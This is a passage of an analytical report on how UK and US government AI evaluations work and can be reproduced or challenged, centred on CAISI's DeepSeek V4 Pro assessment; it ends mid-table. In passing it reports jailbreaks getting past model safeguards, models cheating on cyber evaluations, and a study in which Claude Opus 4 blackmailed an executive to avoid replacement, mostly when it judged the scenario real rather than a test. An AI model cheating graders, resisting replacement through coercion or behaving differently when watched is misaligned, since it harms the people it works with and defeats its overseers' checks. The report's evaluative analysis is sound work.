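# Making government AI model evaluations reproducible and open to challenge

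## What official AI evaluations are and how they reach policy

An official evaluation is a test of an AI model's capabilities, safeguards or risks that a government body runs or commissions. Britain and the United States have carried out such tests since 2024, often on models that companies share with them before release. The findings can influence when a company releases a model, which AI tools US federal agencies buy, and how the US government treats Chinese developers, so a wrong finding could do serious harm. Outsiders' ability to discover a mistake depends largely on how much the testing body discloses, and their ability to get it corrected depends on whether someone with authority is required to consider their challenge.

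### The parts of an evaluation

Readers usually see an evaluation reported as a single claim, such as "this model can break into a company's network." That claim depends on the model version, the scaffold, the tasks, the grader, the score and the written conclusion. People can dispute any of these, so it helps to identify which one they are disputing.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, published a good example of an official AI evaluation on 1 December 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had compromised a simulated company network without human help.

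The model version is the exact model and the settings it ran with. The technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), covers those two models and the older GPT-5.6 Sol, all with their cyber safeguards switched off. UK AISI warned that the results do not describe the models as the public uses them.

The scaffold is the software that gives a model tools, instructions and repeated attempts during a test. A score reflects both the model and its scaffold. UK AISI found that raising the usual cap on how much computing an agent can use changes its measured capability, and even how fast the whole field appears to be advancing.

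The task used one large network, named Zero Energy. It had stronger security than the institute's earlier test network, and its builders had not deliberately left a way in. However, it had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Such details determine how far a result applies to a real company.

The grader is the person or program that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Checking a break-in can be fairly mechanical, but marking a long answer about chemistry takes an expert or another AI model, and either can be wrong. A grader that checks only the final answer will also count a cheat as a success. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

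*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. UK AISI says the two newer models solved the range in every *completed* run, so readers would also need to know how many runs did not finish, and why.

The last part is the written conclusion, which in this case was that cyber capability had advanced rapidly since April 2026. Officials mostly read this part. It can be wrong even when everything before it is right, because someone has to judge what twelve successes against an undefended simulation imply about the real world.

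### The two testing bodies

The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), while the federal government was adopting "super intelligence" as its term for AI. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) describes that change in terminology. This report uses the name CAISI because the body's evaluations of Chinese models first came out under it.

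CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director lasted only days in April 2026, the next lasted a few months, and the head of NIST is now also its acting director. According to the same report, the centre has stopped publishing its research and officials have been asked to report informally to the White House.

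CAISI's remit includes both measuring AI systems and promoting American AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it the job of leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre is also meant to assess the systems of "adversary" countries for security flaws and hidden malicious behaviour, and to work towards American dominance of international standards. Slides that NIST (2026) presented in March list support for the adoption of American AI, at home and abroad, among the centre's focus areas. This mix of duties gives a Chinese company an obvious reason to distrust CAISI's measurements, and CAISI's word alone would do little to reassure it, although none of this shows that a particular measurement is biased.

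CAISI has no general power to demand a model, so it relies on voluntary agreements. The first, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. It also noted that developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

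According to the March slides, such agreements provide privileged access before and after release, a waiver of the terms of service so that testers may attack the model, and confidential sharing of results so that the developer can improve its safeguards. Under a different kind of agreement, research groups and companies such as METR, RAND and Scale AI give CAISI access to private benchmarks and proprietary data. These agreements give CAISI access it could not get otherwise, but they also mean that much of the evidence belongs to someone else or is covered by a promise of confidentiality.

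UK AISI was founded in 2023 and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It too was first called a "safety" institute and later renamed a "security" institute. It had studied more than 30 advanced systems by December 2025, when it published its first Frontier AI Trends Report. It too depends on voluntary collaboration with developers. The two bodies jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024. In July 2026, UK AISI published their joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

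### From a finding to a decision

The oldest route is advice to a developer before release, and the practice is well documented. NIST describes the agreements as a means of "driving voluntary product improvements." Testers tell the company about weaknesses they find, and the company may fix them. Because these exchanges are confidential, it is harder for outsiders to trace what any single finding changed.

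Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person could have access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

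The evidence behind the order came from Amazon researchers, not from an official evaluation. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards, so that it identified software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to demonstrate an attack. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI researchers later tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June.

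The test may have ended the ban, but that is an inference from the order of events. The order itself looks solid, since Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* also places CAISI's review before the lifting. However, the public learns of CAISI's opinion here through the company it favoured. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports Lutnick's own explanation, which was that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

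A presidential order of 2 June 2026 creates a more formal and explicit route from tests to policy. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the order directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. They also have to decide how capable a model must be to count as "covered". The accompanying framework is voluntary, though Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes a government-managed review window before release.

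Procurement is a milder case. In March 2026 CAISI signed an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing agency. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) commits CAISI to help develop evaluation methods, guidelines and measuring tools for USAi, the platform through which agencies try out and adopt AI systems. MeriTalk's *GSA, NIST Launch AI Evaluation Standards Partnership* adds that CAISI will select and interpret benchmarks and do hands-on testing. The agreement does not make CAISI the judge of which model an agency should buy, but whoever chooses the benchmarks has some influence over who does well on them, so a vendor could reasonably care about that choice. So far, any claim that an agency has bought or refused a product because of a CAISI score is a guess.

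The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directly assigns CAISI to research advanced Chinese models and, "as appropriate", publish the results, including how closely the models follow Communist Party talking points. CAISI has since assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and models from DeepSeek, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It also chairs a task force whose stated goals include distributing findings to national security agencies. The task force has members from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The assignment and this channel for delivering results are documented, but any link from a CAISI finding to a specific restriction on a Chinese product is an inference.

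Official results can also support a company's own judgement of risk. UK AISI stated that its Zero Energy result supports OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level in the company's own scheme. This statement does not show that the test led to the rating. The result also reached the wider public through Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which, Constantin reported, told organisations to reassess their resilience. A network manager who acts on that advice relies on the evaluation without having seen a transcript from it.

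### Reproduction, replication and reanalysis

People who doubt a finding often ask whether it "replicates", which can mean three different things. Suppose a government body gives a model 100 hacking exercises, with one attempt at each. The model solves 60, and the body publishes a score of 60%.

Reproduction means repeating the analysis with the same data and methods. An outsider applies the same grader to the saved transcripts and should get 60 again. If she gets 54, somebody has made a mistake in the grading or the arithmetic. She can also rerun the same model on the same exercises with the same scaffold. Scores vary from run to run, so 57 or 63 would not be a concern, but 35 would suggest that the set-up differs from what the body described.

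Reanalysis keeps the data and changes a choice in the method. Suppose a model succeeded in 60 of 100 attempts, but in 8 of those successes it found the answer in a file the testers had accidentally left accessible. Counting those 8 attempts as failures lowers the success rate from 60% to 52%. Excluding them leaves 52 successes in 92 attempts, or about 57%. All three figures are calculated correctly, but they measure slightly different things. If a policy depends on whether the model scores above 55%, the choice of method can change the outcome.

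Replication tests the same claim with new data or an independently built test. If another laboratory writes 100 exercises of its own and the model solves 40, that result casts doubt on a broad conclusion such as "the model can do most routine hacking tasks". It does not by itself refute the first score, since the new exercises may be harder. Replication is also the best chance of catching faulty exercises, because reproducing the original work can yield the same wrong mark every time.

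DeepSeek V4 Pro is close to a real example, because both UK AISI and CAISI have tested it. UK AISI found that on cyber tasks it and GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. CAISI ran its own evaluation, and its capability tests also cover software engineering, general reasoning and mathematics. If the two bodies disagree about how far the model trails the leading ones, that may be because they measured different things. An outsider could tell only by comparing the tasks and scoring methods.

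### Who might object, and with what

Anthropic could challenge the Amazon report's conclusion because it had the report, the models, a staff of specialists and two weeks of direct contact with the government. It obtained the evidence and ran the same problems on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic accepted that the bypass worked but disputed the written conclusion that it had exposed some unusual danger. The public had much less information. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not disclosed the order itself.

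Others are in a worse position. A rival that loses federal business may suspect that the chosen benchmarks favor a competitor's product, but it cannot show this without the tasks and settings. Anyone, including the developer, can run a DeepSeek or Z.ai model because its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public. But if CAISI used private tasks, they would also need those tasks to reproduce the evaluation. If the model is an unreleased American one, outsiders have neither the model nor the tasks.

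A citizen may instead think a finding is too favorable. Anthropic reported that its new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Tom's Hardware pointed out that a filter tuned to one known technique does nothing about undiscovered ones. A security researcher who shares that worry would want to know which other attacks CAISI tried before it called the safeguards strong, how many attempts it made, and what it counted as a failure.

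An objector who gets all of this and finds a real error still needs somewhere to take it. Anthropic had the Commerce Department's attention because the two were already negotiating over the ban. A foreign developer, a small vendor or a private researcher would need a procedure with an office that must accept the complaint, a deadline for an answer, and someone other than the original testers to decide whether the finding stands.

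## One official evaluation taken apart: DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro, a model with public weights. In an evaluation published on 1 May, CAISI (2026) estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the US frontier, meaning the most capable American models then publicly available. CAISI judged it roughly equal to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old, and called it the most capable Chinese model it had tested.

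In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek conceded that the model's reasoning trailed the best models by roughly three to six months. CAISI described a wider disagreement, because it read DeepSeek's own scores as showing that V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. Both sides therefore accept that V4 Pro is behind, but they differ by a few months on how far.

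### The tests

CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) in five domains. These are its scores beside those of three American models:

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimated) | Public |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% | Public |
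| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% | Private |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% | Public |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% | Public |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 79% | 63% | none | 46% | Restricted |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% | Public |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% | Public |
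| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% | Public |
| All | Overall score | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 | |

V4 Pro's weaknesses are concentrated in a few tests. It beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests, and came within a point of it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond (285 hard hacking challenges), PortBench (rewriting command-line programs in another programming language) and ARC-AGI-2.

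For tasks that require tools, CAISI used a simple scaffold, the "ReAct" agent built into the testing software Inspect. The model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result, then repeats these steps until it finishes or runs out of budget. The budget was one million "weighted tokens" for CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench, and half that for SWE-Bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software faults. A token is a short piece of text. Output tokens count in full, distinct input tokens count at 23%, and total input, including everything the agent rereads, counts at 2%. An agent that wrote 300,000 tokens, read a million distinct ones and took in 15 million altogether would use 830,000 weighted tokens (300,000 + 230,000 + 300,000).

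### From nine scores to one

CAISI combined the results with a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The formula is

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ (theta) is the model's capability, and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI looked for the values of θ and δ that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, though V4 Pro took only nine of the benchmarks.

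The formula makes comparisons between models easy. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), so when two models attempt the same task the difficulty cancels out and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in θ. CAISI publishes θ on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, or 2.3 such steps, and 3^2.3 is about 12.5. (CAISI later described the scale as a tenfold increase per 400 points, which gives about 14. The tripling is evidently a rounded figure.)

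Having 12.5 times the odds of solving a task means solving fewer than 12.5 times as many tasks. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, the statistical model predicts that GPT-5.5 solves it about 93% of the time. If V4 Pro solves it 10% of the time, the prediction for GPT-5.5 is 58%.

The gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini is much less certain. It is 51 points, and if the two errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is √(28² + 46²), or about 54, so the two models could be equal. But CAISI estimated both scores in one fit with the same task difficulties, so the errors may well be correlated. A positive correlation of only about 0.12 would bring the combined uncertainty below 51, so the published figures aren't enough to tell which model is ahead.

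A single θ also assumes that one kind of ability explains performance on every benchmark, which fits V4 Pro's results poorly. GPT-5.5's odds of success are about five times V4 Pro's on the hacking benchmark, but only about 1.3 times on FrontierScience. Ratios for whole benchmarks should be smaller than 12.5, because every benchmark includes tasks that both models solve or both fail, but that hardly explains why the gap nearly disappears on some benchmarks and not on others.

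The overall score therefore depends on the weights. CAISI gave each domain equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. If the fit contained only V4 Pro's nine benchmarks, the hacking and abstract reasoning tests would each carry a fifth of the weight and PortBench a tenth. Together, these three tests, where V4 Pro trails most, would make up half the total weight. The other seven benchmarks in the fit may change those shares, and CAISI does not explain how.

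### From one score to eight months

To convert the gap in points into months, CAISI plotted each model's score against its release date and looked for the first American model to reach V4 Pro's level, which was GPT-5. CAISI also drew trend lines through each country's leading models, which gave a similar lead of roughly eight months.

CAISI gave no margin of error for its eight-month estimate, but a rough one is easy to work out. If GPT-5 scored about 800, the American frontier rose about 460 points in the eight months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, or nearly 60 a month. An error of 28 points then amounts to about two weeks. Sampling error therefore matters little compared with the choice of benchmarks.

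The match with GPT-5 is hard to check because GPT-5 is missing from the evaluation's score table. CAISI published GPT-5 scores on four of the same benchmarks in December 2025, in an evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. V4 Pro scores higher on all four: 74% to 63% on SWE-Bench Verified, 90% to 87% on GPQA, 96% to 92% on SMT 2025 and 97% to 92% on OTIS-AIME. However, CAISI may have changed its settings between the two evaluations, and GPT-5 may be well ahead on other tests. Somebody who wanted to challenge the eight-month figure would start with these scores, but would need the rest of GPT-5's results to go further.

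### What an outsider can repeat

Anyone with enough computing power can run V4 Pro on the seven benchmarks with public tasks, using the same agent and token budgets. The American models' scores are harder to reproduce. CAISI said in a later report that it had tested GPT-5.5 with some safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not lower its capability scores. The GPT-5.5 scores in that report match the May scores, so the May scores probably came from the same version, which the public cannot use.

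ARC-AGI-2's semi-private tasks belong to the ARC Prize Foundation, so an outsider would need its cooperation to run them. Only CAISI can run PortBench, which it owns. For the hacking score, CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the 285 challenges and used the item response model to estimate the result for the full set. This is a legitimate use of the method, but CAISI did not disclose how many challenges it ran or how it chose them. An outsider could run all 285 and get a better figure, but still wouldn't know how CAISI arrived at 32%.

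The evaluation page contains no transcripts, task-by-task results or fitting code, so outsiders cannot rerun the calculation that produced 800. It also doesn't explain how PortBench, which awards partial credit, fits a formula for tasks that a model either solves or fails. CAISI promised a fuller account of its method "in the near future" and a description of PortBench at a later date. Seven months later, in early December 2026, NIST's list of the centre's output included neither. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) published a NIST report on statistical models for AI benchmarks, but that was in February, before CAISI made the promise.

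### The criticisms

Brand and Lambert (2026) made the most specific criticism in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, an issue of a newsletter on open models. They traced the large gap to the same three benchmarks and objected to each: CAISI had run only part of the hacking test, PortBench was private, and CAISI had scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. The first two objections hold, but the third looks weaker because CAISI's scoring seems to have lowered the American results too. A reader's comment on the essay *How far behind are open models?* listed official scores of 85% for GPT-5.5 and about 69% for Opus 4.6, compared with CAISI's 79% and 63%.

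Brand and Lambert also pointed to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rival measure from the research group Epoch AI, which has put the gap between open and closed models at roughly three to seven months since early 2025. That index also uses item response theory, so the statistical method probably doesn't explain the difference between the estimates. The choice of benchmarks is a more likely cause. Brand and Lambert disagree about the true gap, which Lambert thinks is larger.

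Private tests raise a broader suspicion. A commenter on the forum Hacker News, ollin, offered two readings of CAISI's table. DeepSeek might have tuned its model to public benchmarks, so that it did worse on unfamiliar tasks. Or the US government was reporting that American models win on tests that only the US government can run. (The comment wrongly counted CTF-Archive-Diamond among the private tests.)

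CAISI responds that it committed to its benchmark suite in advance and did not pick tests by their results. If so, that rules out one serious kind of cherry-picking, but the evaluation page has no dated list that would let a reader confirm it. The commitment also covers only the suite, not the choice of which results to chart. One of CAISI's charts sets DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks beside tests from CAISI's suite "on which DeepSeek V4 lags behind U.S. models". A chart of the seven suite tests absent from DeepSeek's report would have looked different, because V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of them.

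*How far behind are open models?*, published outside government with its data and code, offers better support for CAISI. It compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. The open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. CAISI's figure of eight months and DeepSeek's of three to six fit that pattern well, which favours the first of ollin's readings. According to the essay, the gap on private benchmarks may be overstated. On ARC-AGI-2, for example, testers send the tasks to closed models through the developers' services, so those developers have had more chance to see them.

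Brand and Lambert also object to the scaffold. Developers train models to work inside elaborate coding tools such as Claude Code, so a bare loop may not bring out what they can do. CAISI's defence is that it used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's own GPQA result, scoring 90% against DeepSeek's 90.1%. This is good evidence that CAISI loaded and ran the model correctly. But GPQA is a multiple-choice exam, so the match is weak evidence of how well V4 Pro performs as an agent.

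DeepSeek's and CAISI's results differ on SWE-Bench Verified, where the scaffold affects scores. *DeepSeek-V4* lists 80.6% for V4 Pro and 80.8% for Opus 4.6, almost a tie, while CAISI got 74% and 79%. DeepSeek used its own agent framework and allowed up to 500 steps. CAISI acknowledged that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, scaffold and token budget. Because CAISI published those settings, an outsider could at least test the explanation.

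CAISI's cost finding rests on a comparison with only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI excluded models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, but did not define "significantly". Filtering by price per token can also exclude a model that costs more per token but needs fewer tokens. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks CAISI could use, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. UK AISI compared V4 Pro with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and found a much larger gap. On cyber tasks that both models solved every time, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

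The remaining problem is the evaluator's national interest, which no technical setting can remove. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. But not all of CAISI's findings have favored American models. The 2025 evaluation found that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, while the 2026 evaluation found DeepSeek usually cheaper, a result that an evaluator bent on flattering American companies could have left out.

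Other estimates of the gap vary widely. Epoch AI puts open models three months behind on average. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, puts V4 Pro only 2.2 months behind. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* describes DeepSeek's own figure as broadly consistent with an American lead of about seven months, and ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* suggests that the model is further behind than DeepSeek admits. Eight months is at the high end of these estimates. It looks reasonable for a suite that relies on unfamiliar tasks, but it would be a poor guide to how V4 Pro compares on mathematics.

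### Scoring political narratives

The September 2025 evaluation covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models. It also reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

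For the narrative test, CAISI asks politically sensitive questions and measures the average percentage of party talking points that a model's answers align with. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, against 2% to 3% for the American models. The difference is real but small in English, which the "four times" ratio does not show on its own.

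By December 2025 CAISI had expanded the set of questions and talking points. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and CAISI warned that these figures were not directly comparable with the September ones. Without that warning, readers could mistake the change from 12% to 26% for a steep rise in propaganda. Someone has to decide which statements count as misleading and whether an answer "aligns" with them, so an outsider would need the questions, the talking points and the graded answers to check the score. The V4 Pro evaluation has no narrative score.

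### A fuller report on GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, is much easier to check. The 21-page report describes each benchmark and how CAISI scored it, lists Z.ai's claims beside CAISI's findings, and specifies which models ran with safeguards off. It also discloses that CAISI used a mathematics prompt supplied by Z.ai, and that scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. This six-month gap is not strictly comparable with V4 Pro's eight months, because CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2 from the suite and added ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks.

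The report also gives standard errors, which measure how much a score would vary by chance. For a success rate p on n tasks, the standard error is about √(p(1 − p)/n). For GLM-5.2's 75.3% on the 489 tasks of SWE-Bench Verified, this formula gives 2.0 points, which matches the report. The errors for the three American models also fit 489 tasks. But V4 Pro's 73.6% has an error of 2.8 points, which corresponds to only about 250 tasks. CAISI may have run V4 Pro on half the benchmark or calculated that error differently. The table marks only V4 Pro's hacking score as coming from a partial run. An outsider could not have spotted this discrepancy in May, when CAISI published only the percentages.

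### The British result

GLM-5.2 is also a rare case in which two governments tested the same capability in the same model. CAISI found its cyber capability similar to that of Opus 4.6, a model four months older. UK AISI separately tested it on its own set of 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and also found it comparable to Opus 4.6. The tasks and budgets were different, so this is a fairly good replication. It is not wholly independent, because the two bodies work together and CAISI uses Inspect, which UK AISI maintains.

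The agreement weakens on longer tasks. In UK AISI's simulated network attacks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI treated this as weaker evidence because it had few such networks, and added that its set-up probably underestimated open models slightly. V4 Pro also lagged further on longer tasks. UK AISI placed it level with Opus 4.5, which was five months older, on the short tasks, but below Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model than Opus 4.5, on its main simulated network. V4 Pro's lag in "cyber capability" can therefore be five months or more than seven, depending on the length of the task.

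A smaller discrepancy is harder to explain. CAISI's July report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published six days later, gives the same model 24% on the same benchmark. The difference is nearly three standard errors, and the joint assessment does not explain it. The assessment also estimates Kimi K3's overall cyber capability from ExploitBench alone and refers readers to earlier reports for details of the method.

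## What must be recorded for a result to be repeated

The two ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2, 21.4% and 24%, could both be correct. The testers may have used different prompts, token budgets, graders or copies of the model. Any of these differences could plausibly move a score by 2.6 points, and an outsider can rule one out only if both teams recorded what they did.

### The model and its server

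A product name does not identify a model closely enough, because different checkpoints (saved versions of a model) can share it. UK AISI's test network The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 runs. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer checkpoint with the same name later completed them in 6 of 10. Ten attempts each are too few to be sure that the newer checkpoint is better. If the two were equally good, chance alone would split nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time.

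Even one fixed checkpoint can give varying answers. Testers often set a model's "temperature", which controls the randomness in its choice of words, to zero and expect the same output every time. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab (2025) sent one prompt to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because the server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total, which occasionally changes a word and everything after it. When the researchers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the result, all 1,000 answers were identical.

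To repeat a result from a model with public weights, another team needs a cryptographic hash of the weights (a short code that changes if any number in the file does), the serving software and its version, the numerical precision and the sampling settings. For a closed model, the team must rely on the developer's version identifier, the dates of the test, the settings the testers chose and a statement of which safeguards were on.

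### The agent, its budget and its tools

GLM-5.2's dependence on Z.ai's mathematics prompt and the two SWE-Bench scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro suggest that prompts and scaffolds matter a good deal. A description such as "a ReAct agent" is too vague for another team to rebuild the scaffold. They need the exact prompts and the scaffold's code, including the rules for handling failed tool calls and histories that exceed the model's context window.

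The token limit can matter just as much. UK AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. For The Last Ones, UK AISI therefore plots the steps completed against the tokens used. It also discloses that for three older models the curves average 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 runs up to 100 million. A bend in one of those curves at 10 million tokens could come from the change of sample, and readers couldn't tell this from the curve alone. The record should therefore include the token limit, the tokens each run used, and the number of runs averaged at each point.

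Trend estimates also need to state their token limit. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that leading models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that this estimate used a limit of 2.5 million tokens. A team using a higher limit could get a different rate without contradicting AISI's estimate.

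Among tools, internet access needs the most care, because an agent may find the answers online. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, found that agents with web search came across the answer key for about 3% of questions on three popular benchmarks. Blocking the site that hosted the keys cut accuracy on those questions by about 15%. This lowers accuracy over a whole benchmark by less than half a percentage point, so the effect is minor, at least for now. Recording the tools, the network rules and the pages each agent opened would let someone else measure it.

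### The grader

SWE-Bench grades a software fix by running tests on it. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) generated additional tests and found 345 fixes that the benchmark had wrongly counted as correct. The corrections affected 24% of the leaderboard entries for SWE-Bench Verified and changed 11 rankings.

Regrading the model's answers is the easiest check an outsider can make, because it doesn't require running the model again. The outsider needs the transcripts, the reference answers and the grading code. If an AI model did the grading, the record should also include the grading model's version, its instructions, and a sample of answers that people graded independently.

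### Models that have seen the test, or recognise it

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the benchmark behind the joint assessment of Kimi K3. It scored 39.0% on a version made from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a company blog. The 61-point gap may be due to training on the test tasks, or the newer vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit. To find out which, another team would need the date each task became public and the date the model's training data ended. It could then compare older and newer tasks of similar difficulty.

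In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that evaluates models on hidden, previously unseen test data, beginning with models that interpret images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Hiding the data protects scores from being inflated by prior exposure, but it also means that outsiders cannot run the test themselves.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive who planned to replace it. The model resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that the situation seemed to be a test. This difference doesn't prove cause and effect, because the researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote. A model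 could also recognise a test without mentioning it. Testers can at least save the model's written reasoning and report how often it mentioned that it might be in a test, and how they counted those mentions.

### How far chance alone can move a score

In CAISI's evaluation, Opus 4.6 scored 79% on SWE-Bench Verified and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74%. Suppose that each model made one attempt at 500 tasks, so that they solved 395 and 370. If the two sets of results are independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

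1.96 × √(0.79 × 0.21/500 + 0.74 × 0.26/500) ≈ 0.052

or 5.2 points. The true difference could then lie anywhere from about −0.2 to 10.2 points, so the evaluator can't quite rule out that the models are equally good.

But the results are not really independent, because both models attempted the same tasks. An easy task is easy for both. Suppose that the task-by-task results looked like this:

| | V4 Pro solved | V4 Pro failed |
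|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 solved | 350 | 45 |
| Opus 4.6 failed | 20 | 85 |

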